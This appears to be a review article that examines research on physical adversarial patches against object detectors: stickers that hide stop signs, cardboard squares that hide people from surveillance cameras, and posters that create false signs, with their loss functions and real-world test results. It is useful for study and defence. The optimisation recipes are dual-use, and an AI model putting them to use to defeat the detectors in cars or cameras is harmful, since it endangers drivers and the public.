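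Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch's false label is the problem. YOLO's loss penalises wrong boxes and wrong classes only in the grid cells responsible for an object. DPatch's label contains one object, the patch, so nearly all of the loss comes from one cell. Suppose the loss starts at 10, with 8 from the patch's cell and 2 from the objectness of real objects elsewhere. Once the network detects the patch, the loss falls to about 2, even though the network still detects every real object. Hiding those objects would lower the loss by only about 2 more. Lee and Kolter often saw the detector report the patch with high confidence and keep its other detections, as Brown and colleagues had predicted.

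When the loss uses the true labels, every grid cell that a real object's box overlaps contributes to it. The loss is highest when the network misses every object, so the optimisation continues to suppress the detection of each one.

### Missed objects or extra boxes?

A patch trained to maximise the detector's loss can cause false boxes as well as missed objects, because both raise the loss. Lee and Kolter's patch also attracted most of the candidate boxes, and it developed zebra stripes. Zebra had the lowest average precision of any class at the 0.001 threshold, at 1.27, as one would expect if the detector kept detecting zebras on the patch. *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022) attributes the success of both DPatch and Lee and Kolter's attack to a salient patch that produces false positives.

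The best evidence on this comes from *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), from the research organisation RAND. It used Lee and Kolter's method against versions of Faster R-CNN trained on aerial pictures, and reported recall alongside mAP. One version was trained to detect four types of vehicle in photographs taken by aircraft, and another to detect a single type of military vehicle in drone photographs. The recall and mAP figures below are averages over several IoU levels.

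| Patch | Four vehicle types: mAP / recall | One vehicle type: mAP / recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Random pattern, 320 × 320 pixels | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Optimised, 160 × 160 pixels | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.14 / 0.74 |
| Optimised, 320 × 320 pixels | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

In the right-hand column, mAP falls sharply while recall barely changes. The detector still finds the vehicle but surrounds it with false detections, so this is mostly a creation attack. The same method produced a different failure in the left-hand column, where the large patch makes the detector miss nearly every vehicle. Recall drops to 0.01, compared with 0.38 for a random pattern of the same size, which hides some vehicles just by covering them.

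In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) left out the false boxes on the patch when they computed mAP, to measure only the effect on objects elsewhere. A universal patch in the corner of the image still lowered YOLOv2's mAP on VOC from 76.85 to 56.24. This drop is far smaller than DPatch's, but it is much better evidence that a patch can hide objects it does not touch.

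### How the effect crosses the image

A convolutional network computes each value in a layer from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, often 3 × 3 values. Stacking layers widens a value's receptive field, the area of the image it depends on. In the last part of YOLOv2, each grid cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of the image, so each further 3 × 3 layer extends the receptive field by 32 pixels on every side. After several such layers, a cell's prediction depends on pixels far outside the object in that cell.

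Context around an object helps a detector identify it. A blurred shape on a road is more likely to be a car than the same shape in the sky, and a network that processes the whole image in one pass can learn such associations from its training data. This use of context also allows a patch to affect the detection of objects elsewhere in the picture.

Saha and colleagues tested this explanation by training a version of YOLOv2 with 1 × 1 filters in its late layers, which process one position at a time and so do not widen the receptive field. The corner patch had no effect on this network, whose mAP was 59.55 before the attack and 59.57 after it. This strongly supports the explanation. But on clean images the restricted network was 17 points less accurate than the ordinary YOLOv2, and hardly more accurate than the ordinary YOLOv2 was under attack. Part of that loss may come from large objects,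 which extend beyond its smaller receptive field.

If a patch works through the receptive field, its effect should fade with distance, and several results suggest that it does. McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser (2020), in *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples*, optimised a 100 × 100 pixel patch to hide people from YOLOv3. With the patch at the edge of the image, the detector's average confidence in the person was 0.80 higher than with the patch in the interior. When they kept the patch within 25 pixels of the person, confidence fell to zero at the vast majority of positions. A random-noise patch of the same size had almost no effect. The study used only 32 training images and 3 test images, but the difference is very large.

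*SwitchPatch* (2025) describes an attack on stop-sign detection that the attacker can switch on with a separate trigger. Its success rate on YOLOv5 fell from 95.5% to 51.5% as the trigger moved away from the sign, and the trigger had negligible influence beyond 30 centimetres. The paper suggests this is due to the detector's limited receptive field and too little variation in the trigger's position during optimisation. If the second cause is important, training with more varied positions would extend the range.

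The 2026 attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches* automatically searches for the best patch position. It favours high-contrast areas close to objects, where patches tend to suppress detections more strongly. Saha and colleagues also found that their attack weakened as the patch shrank.

Researchers who design defences treat a patch's distance from the object as part of the attacker's abilities. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) separates patches over an object, close to it and far from it, since an attacker who can reach the object has more options. *DetectorGuard* (2021) proves that, for 28.6% of the objects in VOC, no far-away patch of the kind considered can defeat its defence, assuming a detector that makes no mistakes on clean images. The method can't rule out a successful patch for the remaining objects, though one may not exist.

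### Competition between candidate boxes

A remote patch can also displace real objects from the list of proposals. Faster R-CNN sends only about 300 proposals to its second stage, so if a patch produces enough high-scoring ones, some proposals for real objects are dropped. Non-maximum suppression removes near-duplicates on the patch, but boxes of different sizes and shapes survive it. This explanation fits Liu and colleagues' maps, though they did not count how many real objects were displaced.

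YOLO has no such quota. Non-maximum suppression affects only overlapping boxes, so a false box in the corner cannot remove a person in the middle of the image. The patch has to lower the person's own score, and it can do this only through the features that the patch and the person share. The standard COCO evaluation can also make boxes compete, since it counts at most 100 per image.

Hartnett and colleagues tracked each part of Faster R-CNN's loss while optimising their patches. The classification loss rose most and the objectness loss also rose substantially, while the loss for the position of the final boxes fell. So the patches worked by changing what the detector recognised, and hardly at all by moving its boxes.

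In a transformer, each part of the image collects information from the other parts according to attention weights that add up to one, so a patch that attracts more attention leaves less for everything else. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) describes patches optimised to draw attention away from the rest of the image in DETR. A patch near the top left corner reduced mAP on 100 COCO images to as low as 2.07, even though the score excluded boxes lying mostly on the patch.

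### Remote patches in front of a camera

Lee and Kolter gave the first demonstration of a remote patch in front of a camera. They printed the patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam while YOLOv3 ran live on the video. The patch stopped the detector from reporting objects that it did not touch, including moving ones, as long as the patch stayed still. It had less effect on objects farther away. When placed at the side of the picture, it had to be larger to hide distant objects, and it failed on those that the detector was very confident about. Lee and Kolter's claim that the patch can go "anywhere in the image" and hide everything therefore goes further than their results. They also give no success rate for the webcam test, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

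Hartnett and colleagues tried the same method outdoors and found no frame in which a patch worked. They fixed printed patches about 1.2 metres wide to a jeep, laid others along its route in the Californian desert, and filmed from a drone, mostly at a height of about 120 metres. The same patches did produce false detections in close-up phone photographs, and digital copies worked when pasted into the desert footage, so neither the patches nor the desert background caused the failure.

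The likely cause is scale. One of the patches was optimised on satellite pictures in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponded to 48 metres on the ground. The printed version was about 40 times too small. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the real-world threat "may be overstated", but they used random resizing for only one of their patches, and the resizing did not help. Their result is a good reason to be cautious about digital tests, but it is weaker evidence about what a better-prepared attacker could do.

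Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, matched the size of the patch to the car more closely. They attacked a YOLOv3 trained on aerial images, using either a patch on the car's roof or three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. They optimised both to lower the highest objectness score in the image. In digital tests, the strips reduced the objectness of cars by 85.5% on average, and the roof patch by 72.6%.

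Much of the drop in mAP did not depend on the optimised pattern. The mAP was 56.2 on clean images, 27.3 with randomly patterned strips and 7.5 with optimised strips. With the roof patch, it was 20.0 for a random pattern and 6.0 for the optimised one.

Outdoors, the order reversed, and the roof patch worked better than the strips. Woo and Lee filmed parked cars in sunlight from about 40 metres up and compared the average objectness with and without each patch. With the roof patch, two cars kept 25% and 29% of their original scores. With the strips, they kept 43% and 75%. In Woo and Lee's explanation, the strips depend on an exact arrangement of car, pattern and background, and small errors in placement or changes in viewpoint disturb it. A patch on the roof moves with the car and stays in view. The strips also lay right beside the cars, so a patch farther away would probably have done worse.

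Driving footage is a harder test because the scene keeps changing. Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, trained YOLOv5s on dashcam images and optimised a patch to maximise only the confidence part of the loss. Mu then digitally inserted the patch into 100 videos, where it moved around the picture and changed size. The detector's mAP fell from 0.46 to 0.22. The patch must sometimes have covered objects, which could explain part of the drop. Mu shows one example image in which a plain white patch leaves detections intact, but does not measure the white patch's effect on the videos.

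A patch that does not touch an object can also change the label a detector gives it. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) put printed patches underneath traffic lights and made detectors report red lights as green.

The tests by Woo and Lee, by Mu and in *SwitchPatch* all use YOLOv3 or YOLOv5. Woo and Lee chose an older network partly because it has an explicit objectness score for the patch to attack. Kumar and Agarwal found small drops in performance on YOLOv8 to YOLOv11, but their results don't show how well these attacks work on newer versions, because their patches weren't optimised to hide objects from a detector.

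## How can a patch hide the object it is attached to?

A patch attached to an object can hide it more easily than a remote patch can. The attached patch covers part of the object, moves with it, and lies within the image area that the candidate boxes around the object depend on. The attacker can also use a narrower loss than those used for remote patches, one that lowers only the score of the object to be hidden.

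### The vanishing loss

Because one surviving candidate box is enough for detection, Eykholt and colleagues built their loss on the highest score in any box:

J(x) = max P(s, b, y, x), over all cells s and boxes b

Here y is the class to hide, and P is the probability that YOLOv2 assigns to this class in box b of grid cell s in image x. Training adjusts the patch to minimize the average of J over many images.

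The maximum score matters because one box can stay above the detection threshold even when the average is low. In a hypothetical example, three boxes fit a stop sign and the threshold is 0.25. If two boxes score near zero but the third scores above 0.25, the detector still reports the sign.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Average | Highest | Sign detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | yes |
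| Patch A | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.45 | yes |
| Patch B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 | no |

Patch A has the lower average, but the detector still finds the sign through box 1, while patch B hides the sign. Training on the maximum leads to patches like B because the gradient at each step comes only from the box with the highest score. Training lowers box 1's score until box 2's is higher, then lowers box 2's, and so on. Once the highest score is below the threshold, all the others are too, and the detector no longer reports the sign.

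Lee and Kolter train the patch to increase the detector's entire training loss, which also rises when the detector predicts false boxes. The vanishing loss doesn't count false boxes, so the patch can improve only by making the detector miss the object.

### Posters and stickers on stop signs

Stop signs were a natural first target because they all look alike, so the attacker knows what surface the patch will be on. Eykholt and colleagues made a poster that covers the whole face of the sign, and a pair of rectangular stickers for its top and bottom. They added two terms to the vanishing loss to help the pattern still work after it is printed and filmed.

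One term rewards smoothness by penalising the pattern's total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Without it, the patterns came out very pixelated and worked less well as the camera moved away, presumably because fine detail blurs at a distance. The other term is a non-printability score, which penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, point out that researchers usually compute this score against a generic list of colours rather than the output of the printer they use. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that the colours will print correctly.

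The researchers started filming about 9 metres from the sign and stopped when it left the view. They used YOLOv2 to make the patterns, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to make them. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector reported no stop sign.

| | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% (202 of 236) | 85.9% (189 of 220) |
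| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% (156 of 215) | 40.2% (84 of 209) |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% (210 of 247) | 58.9% (146 of 248) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% (146 of 230) | 18.9% (47 of 249) |

On YOLOv2, the stickers worked almost as well indoors as a poster covering the whole sign. The poster's larger area helped much more on Faster R-CNN, where it hid the sign about twice as often as the stickers did in outdoor tests. At the end of each video, as the sign moved out of the picture, part of the stickers went with it and the detector began to find the sign again. The poster didn't have this problem, probably because some of its pattern was always in view.

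The Faster R-CNN figures need some caution. That detector had a threshold of 80%, so a sign it recognised with 70% confidence counted as hidden. The study also gives no figures for an ordinary sign filmed in the same way. The frames come from a few seconds of video and look much alike, so 200 frames are much weaker evidence than 200 separate trials.

### Hidden layers and plausible backgrounds

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, set out to make stickers that work from farther away and from the side. Their loss has three parts:

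box confidence + stop-sign probability + 0.1 / D

The first two parts of the loss are lowest when the detector neither finds an object nor recognises a stop sign. The third uses features from the hidden layers, the stages of the network before its final output. To compute D, the researchers gave the network two images that differed only in the stickers. They took the features at the sign's position in several hidden layers, averaged each feature over that area, and added up the squared differences between the two images. Dividing by D makes the loss fall as these differences grow. The aim is to disrupt the sign's features before later layers can use them.

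The researchers also changed the training images. They used a search engine to find pictures of roads and stop signs, and placed the altered sign where a real one would stand. A detector recognises a sign on a roadside pole more easily than one floating in front of a random photograph, so the sign on the pole is harder to hide. Patterns that worked only in implausible scenes therefore failed during training, and the optimisation could correct them.

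Their tests with printed stickers support this reasoning. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| Detector | Pole | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | yes | 92.4% | 53% |
| YOLOv3 | no | 100% | 76.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | yes | 75.1% | 67% |
| Faster R-CNN | no | 91.1% | 81% |

Both detectors missed the sign more often indoors and when it had no pole. Laboratory results such as Eykholt's 85% therefore probably overstate how often the same pattern would hide a sign on a street.

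Plausible backgrounds helped more than the hidden-layer term did. In outdoor tests from straight ahead, at 5 to 25 metres, the backgrounds raised the success rate from 31% to 53% on YOLOv3 and from 43% to 67% on Faster R-CNN. Adding the hidden-layer term then raised the YOLOv3 rate to 60%. The stickers covered 20% to 25% of the sign, which Zhao and colleagues estimate is about the same as Eykholt's. They limited colour saturation instead of using a printability score, because they had noticed that printers reproduce muted colours more faithfully.

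The stickers worked better from far away than from nearby. YOLOv3 missed the sign in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and in 70% at 10 to 15 metres. Part of that difference is due to distance alone, because the detector also missed about 15% of clean signs at the longer distance and almost none at the shorter one. But if we exclude the frames in which it would have missed a clean sign anyway, the stickers still hid about 87% of signs at the longer distance. According to the researchers, the detector is harder to deceive at close range because it recognises a nearby sign more easily.

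They also filmed with a phone from a moving car. At 30 km/h, YOLOv3 missed the sign in 72% of frames on a straight road and in 60% at a crossroads. The paper's conclusion gives only the higher figure. Stickers made using Faster R-CNN also hid the sign from four other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames, while those made using YOLOv3 mostly hid it from other detectors less than 20% of the time.

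### From single frames to a car

A car processes many frames as it passes a sign, but a patch may not have to hide the sign in all of them. Eykholt and colleagues expected a real system to follow the majority of its detections, in which case hiding the sign in 60% or 70% of frames would be enough.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial cars. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still reacted as if the sign were there. These three cars remember a detected sign until they pass its position, so a hiding attack has to keep the sign hidden throughout the approach. A single brief detection can defeat the attack, much as one surviving bounding box does within a frame.

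Wang and colleagues estimate the effect by dividing the approach into short stretches and multiplying the success rates for each. If a patch hides the sign in 80% of frames in each of five stretches, its average success rate is 80%, but its chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. They rebuilt both sticker attacks, printed them, and tested them outdoors on the detectors the attacks were designed for.

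| Attack | Detector | Frames at 5–10 m | Frames at 25–30 m | Average, 0–30 m | Whole approach (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 10.0% | 100% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 56.6% | 100% | 87.1% | 45.1% |

Both attacks were weakest at 5 to 10 metres, which is the main reason the figures in the final column are low. The multiplication treats the stretches as independent, but a patch that works in one stretch on a given day may be more likely to work in the next. If so, the true figures would be higher.

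They then drove the four cars, all from model years 2023 and 2024, past altered stop signs and speed limit signs. The researchers made the stickers with three published attacks, including these two, using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates because the cars' own models are secret. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate model, and in 28 of them the attack failed in all three runs. In the other two, the same car missed the stop sign in all three runs, in one case with a version of Eykholt's stickers and in the other with a version of Zhao's.

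Most of the stickers seem more likely to have failed because they didn't work on the cars' models than because of the cars' memory, which Wang and colleagues suggest is a major reason. In their tests, the one car without such a memory resisted every attack, and the car that the stickers fooled has one. When the researchers tried the two attacks on six other research detectors, including YOLOv8 and DETR, the stickers hid the stop sign in about 40% of frames on average.

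### Hiding people behind a cardboard square

People are harder to hide than stop signs because they vary more in appearance, may face the camera or turn away, and have no fixed spot for a patch. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) presented the first patch intended to hide any person, a printed square about 40 centimetres wide that an intruder could hold in front of the body.

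Thys and colleagues trained the patch on INRIA, a set of photographs that mostly show pedestrians at full length. They ran YOLOv2 on the photographs and recorded the boxes it drew around people. They then pasted the patch into the centre of each box, randomly changing its size, brightness and contrast, adding noise, and rotating it by up to 20 degrees. Because the detector supplies the boxes, nobody has to label the images. An attacker could therefore train a patch on footage from the camera it is meant to defeat, which Thys and colleagues expect would work better than a general collection of photographs.

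The loss has three parts:

L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

- L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. This is the vanishing loss, applied to objectness instead of the probability of a class.
- L_tv is the smoothness term. For each pixel p(i, j), it adds √((p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))²), so abrupt changes between neighbours cost more than gradual ones.
- L_nps is the printability term. For each pixel, it adds the distance to the nearest colour in a list of printable ones.

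The weights α and β, which the researchers set by trial, determine how much attack strength the patch loses in exchange for smoothness and printable colours.

They also tried two alternatives to L_obj. One minimises the probability of the class "person", and the other minimises that probability multiplied by objectness. As a control, they tested a patch of random noise in the same way. The table gives the recall on INRIA's test photographs, with the patches inserted digitally.

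| Patch | Recall | Drop beyond the noise patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | |
| Random noise | 87.14% | |
| Minimises class probability | 77.58% | 9.6 points |
| Minimises class × objectness | 39.31% | 47.8 points |
| Minimises objectness | 26.46% | 60.7 points |

The best patch lowered recall by 73.5 points, but 12.9 of those points come from covering part of the person, since a patch of random noise lowered recall by that much. Accounting for this matters most for the class-loss patch, which hid more than a fifth of people, but fewer than one in ten beyond what noise hid. Shrestha and colleagues argue for such controls in tests on vehicles too, where they found that much of the apparent success against detectors came simply from having an object on the roof.

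The first row is 100% because the researchers used YOLOv2's own detections on the clean photographs as the correct answers. Anyone it missed there isn't counted, so the other figures show how many of its original detections remained. Those figures also depend on the detection threshold, which was 0.4. A patched person with a score of 0.3 counts as hidden here, but would be detected at YOLOv2's default threshold of 0.25.

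### Why objectness was the best target

YOLOv2 multiplies objectness by the class probability, so lowering either one can hide a person. Lowering the probability of "person" also raises that of at least one other class, because a box's class probabilities add up to one. Thys and colleagues found that patches trained on the class probability tended to make the detector assign the person to another class. One such patch resembled a teddy bear, and the detector classified the patch as one.

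That patch actually came from the combined loss, which a patch can also lower by changing the label without hiding the object. Suppose a box has an objectness of 0.8 and a "person" probability of 0.9, so the product is 0.72. If the patch cuts "person" to 0.1 and raises "teddy bear" to 0.85, the product for "person" falls to 0.08 and the loss is low. But objectness is still 0.8, so the detector reports a teddy bear with a score of 0.68. Lowering objectness to 0.1 removes the box under every label.

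Thys and colleagues note that a patch that works by imitating a teddy bear transfers less well to detectors trained without a teddy bear class. The patch trained on objectness is less specific to any one class, even though they placed it only on people during training.

The drift doesn't fully explain the class loss's poor recall figure, because a person relabelled as a teddy bear is no longer detected as a person, which should count as a success. One possible reason is that changing the label is harder than lowering objectness. To change the label, a small patch has to outweigh all the visible evidence of a person with evidence for something else, whereas to lower objectness it only has to reduce the detector's confidence that anything is there. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

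The printed version also worked on video. Thys and colleagues say it works "quite well" in general but give no success rate. Position mattered both in print and in the digital test, where most failures involved patches away from the centre of the person. This would be expected, because training always put the patch in the middle of the person's bounding box. Someone carrying the board would have to hold it at the right height and keep it facing the camera. The patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

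### Person patches on newer detectors

Thys's method is still competitive when the attacker can train on the target. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, used 13 methods to make patches separately for 11 detectors. They measured average precision for people at an IoU of 0.5, where lower means a stronger attack. Thys's method reduced it to 33.9 on average, slightly below the 36.6 for T-SEA, a method from 2023.

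The results vary greatly between detectors. Averaged over the patches made for each detector, precision was 21.7 on YOLOv2, 46.0 on YOLOv5 and 65.1 on YOLOv7, but only 4.6 on Deformable DETR, a transformer. These figures include any effect the patches had by covering people. A defence that finds and removes patches can undo much of the damage, and one raised precision under Thys's attack from 33.9 to 74.4.

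Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone from 3 to 9 metres away. Average precision rose from about 60% to 85% with distance, so the patches became less effective. Zhao's stickers became more effective with distance. The two results may be compatible, because distance blurs the patch but also makes the object harder to recognise. A person 9 metres away is still large and easy to detect, while a stop sign at 25 metres is only a small part of the picture.

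Some newer detectors, such as YOLOv10, have no objectness score to attack. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, minimised YOLOv10's confidence in the class "person" instead. This need not lead to another teddy bear detection, because YOLOv10 scores each class separately, so the "person" score can fall without another class's score rising.

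The researchers trained the patches on INRIA and tested them on COCO. Each patch was half as wide as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. Average precision for people, averaged over several IoU levels, was 0.59 without patches and 0.52 with plain grey squares. In the simplest of the four experiments, optimised patches lowered it by at most 0.16 more than the grey squares did. That experiment included versions of YOLOv10 that the researchers had trained to resist earlier patches.

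This result looks much weaker than the 2019 one, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Bayer and colleagues put patches on only about half of the people, so the effect on those who had one must have been larger than the overall drop. They also scored detections against labels made by people, and COCO's photographs are far more varied than INRIA's pedestrians. Their test with grey squares does show that the optimised pattern still hides people from a recent detector more than just covering them does.

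## How can a patch make a detector report objects that are not there?

A creation attack needs only one candidate box to rise above the detection threshold, whereas a hiding patch has to keep every candidate box around an object below it. Each image has thousands of candidates, so many boxes could produce the false detection. Non-maximum suppression doesn't prevent this, because it always keeps the highest-scoring box of a class.

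A creation attack can be harder than a hiding attack because the patch has to supply all the evidence for the object. On a bare wall, nearly every box starts with an objectness score close to zero. Distance, blur and bad light can help a hiding patch by making the real object harder to recognise, but they weaken a creation patch. Most creation attacks are also targeted, meaning that the detector has to assign a particular label. A false stop sign has to be labelled as a stop sign, while a hiding attack on a real one succeeds however the detector misses it.

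A creation attack also needs a stricter definition of success, because an ordinary photograph of a stop sign may well make a detector report a stop sign without any optimisation. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore accept a pattern only if people don't see the target sign in it (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). When they showed people patterns from NDD, an earlier method that uses an image generator, 68% of participants recognised them as traffic signs.

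### One success may be enough

Hiding an object is harder than creating one because the patch has to suppress every box around the object rather than produce a single box, and timing can add to this difference. Three of the four commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested remember a detected sign, so a hiding attack on them has to work throughout the approach, while a creation attack has to work only once.

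Suppose a car approaches in five stretches, and an attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each. A hiding attack has a 0.5⁵ chance of working throughout, or about 3%. A creation attack has a 1 − 0.5⁵ chance of working at least once, or about 97%. Wang and colleagues prove that this kind of memory makes hiding at least as hard as creation. They put the possible gap between the two success rates at 93.8 percentage points, as in this example, or more.

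The example assumes that both attacks work equally often at any given moment, which only experiments can test. Wang and colleagues' tests on cars covered only hiding attacks.

### False stop signs on a cupboard

Eykholt and colleagues made a sticker that causes YOLOv2 to report a stop sign on a flat surface. They optimised it in two steps, placing it at random positions in the scene:

1. Raise the box confidence (the objectness) until it exceeds 0.2.
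2. Then raise the probability of "stop sign" in that box.

Once the class probability passes 0.5, its product with the box confidence exceeds the threshold of 0.1, and the detector keeps the box. The paper's text describes this order, but the printed formula reverses it, rewarding the class probability only while the box confidence is below 0.2. Once the confidence passes 0.2, the formula is constant, so the optimisation would have nothing left to improve.

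The researchers put several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within about 3 metres. YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The team's stickers for hiding objects from the detector worked in 85% of frames indoors, from up to 9 metres away.

Using several stickers makes success more likely. If four stickers each worked independently in 30% of frames, the detector would report at least one false sign in 76% of frames. The low threshold also helped, because a box that barely meets both conditions scores 0.1, well below YOLOv2's default threshold of 0.25.

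Eykholt and colleagues call these results preliminary because they spent much less time on the creation attack than on the hiding attack. The creation attack was also more sensitive to the sticker's size, its surroundings and the movement of the camera, which they attribute to training with fewer transformations. Its lower success rate is therefore weak evidence that creating objects is harder than hiding them.

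### A pattern for near and far

Zhao and colleagues developed creation attacks further by designing a poster that works over a range of distances. At every distance, they target the finest of YOLOv3's three grids, which has 52 × 52 cells and detects small objects. This grid is easier to fool because it has to recognise objects from few pixels.

From far away, the whole poster looks small enough for the fine grid to detect as one object, but from close up only its central area is about the right size. Zhao and colleagues therefore nest one pattern inside another. Each training step adjusts all of the poster's pixels when it appears small in the training image, and only the centre when it appears large. Because the two patterns share the centre, they must not interfere with each other.

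Training minimises

(1 − C) + β · Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ)²

where C is the box confidence at the grid position of the poster, pⱼ is the probability of class j there, yⱼ is the value the attacker wants for it, and β is a weight. The loss is low when the detector is confident that the poster is an object and assigns it the chosen class. It involves only the poster's position, which the computer works out again for each image, whereas Eykholt's vanishing loss has to check every box in every cell.

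The printed poster was 60 centimetres square. The table gives the share of video frames in which YOLOv3 reported a stop sign on a cloudy day.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | up to 60° | over 98% |
| 10–15 m | up to 45° | over 70% |
| up to 25 m | straight ahead | over 80% |

In sunshine, the poster worked well up to 15 metres, but its success fell quickly beyond that, which the researchers attribute to reflections. Their hiding stickers showed the opposite pattern, working best from far away and at wide angles. A creation patch depends on the camera capturing its details, which are lost at long distances and steep angles.

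Zhao and colleagues also tested both attacks from a moving car, which allows the closest comparison between them.

| Drive | False sign created | Real sign hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road, 6 km/h | 63% | 75% |
| Straight road, 30 km/h | 76% | 72% |
| Crossroads, 6 km/h | 81% | 64% |
| Crossroads, 30 km/h | 78% | 60% |

The creation attack did better than the hiding attack in three of the four drives. But it used a whole poster, while the hiding stickers covered only part of a sign. Optimisation took 30 minutes for the poster and 35 for the stickers.

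The detector also affects which attack is easier. When the researchers ran their outdoor videos through Mask R-CNN, which they had not used to make the patterns, it reported the false sign in 56% of frames but missed the real one in only 9%. They suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which would make false signs easy to create and real ones hard to hide. That can't be the full explanation, because the poster worked on Mask R-CNN in only 2% of indoor frames.

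### Sixty patches in public places

Eykholt's and Zhao's teams filmed their own patches in places they had chosen. For *APRICOT* (2019), Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues at the American research organisation MITRE instead gave printed patches to 20 volunteers with mobile phones. Each volunteer photographed three patches in at least five public places, from various distances and angles. The resulting dataset has 1,011 photographs of 60 patches.

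The patches target ten classes, including apple, cat, clock, person and suitcase. For each class, the researchers made a round and a square patch against each of three detectors: Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet. SSD and RetinaNet produce all their boxes in one pass, as YOLO does. The patches were about 25 centimetres wide, and during training the researchers placed them on random COCO photographs at any rotation.

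Braunegg and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector reports a box with a confidence above 0.30 and an IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch. The IoU limit is low because a patch often produces many small boxes, and raising it to 0.50 made little difference. They ignore boxes more than twice as large as the patch, since these may belong to a real object behind it, such as a bench. For a targeted attack, the box must also have the class chosen for the patch, while any class counts for an untargeted attack.

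In *DISPATCH*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) tested a defence on 873 of these photographs, after first measuring how well the patches work without one. The table compares their baseline with the original results, using only the patches made for each detector. Each cell gives the targeted rate followed by the untargeted rate.

| Detector | Pasted digitally, 2019 | Photographed, 2019 | Same photographs, 2025 |
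|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% / 89% | 17% / 43% | 17% / 59% |
| SSD | 23% / 70% | 6% / 20% | 2% / 32% |
| RetinaNet | 39% / 78% | 3% / 29% | 6% / 37% |
| Average | 37% / 79% | 9% / 31% | 8% / 42% |

In the photographs, the patches produced their target class less than a quarter as often as in the digital test. Their smaller size is a likely reason. They typically filled about 2% of the image in the photographs, compared with 5% to 25% in the digital test and 5% to 50% in training. In 11 photographs, a patch made for Faster R-CNN filled at least 10% of the image, and the detector reported the target class in all 11.

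The two sets of results for the photographs are similar, although the 2025 test was probably not truly white-box, despite being described that way in the paper. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues took their detectors from a different software library, so the weights probably differed from those used to make the patches. They also don't mention the limit on box size in their definition of success. Without that limit, some detections of real objects behind the patch could count as successes, which may explain the higher untargeted rates.

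### Does an untargeted success show that the pattern works?

The untargeted rates are much weaker evidence of the optimised pattern's effect than the targeted rates. Each patch is a real object, a brightly coloured piece of card, that fits none of COCO's 80 classes. In the photographs, the detectors often reported square patches as televisions, books, handbags or kites, and round ones as kites, umbrellas, frisbees or doughnuts. These labels fit the shape and colours of the card. Braunegg and colleagues suggest that "kite" is common because kites have similar bright colours.

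Patches made for other detectors worked nearly as well. Faster R-CNN reported an object on 43% of the patches made for it, 39% of those made for SSD and 33% of those made for RetinaNet. The dataset has no plain coloured cards in the same places for comparison, so we can't tell from these results how much the pattern adds.

PAD, one of the defences that Ma, Aldeen and colleagues tested, looks for patches and replaces them with black pixels. This provides a rough test of whether the attack needs an adversarial pattern. With PAD in place, Faster R-CNN's targeted success rate fell from 17.1% to 3.7%, but its untargeted success rate fell only from 58.9% to 39.8%. On SSD, the untargeted rate barely changed, from 31.5% to 30.1%. PAD may have missed some patches, but the researchers also saw both detectors report the blacked-out areas as objects. A large share of the untargeted successes therefore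 probably needs no adversarial pattern.

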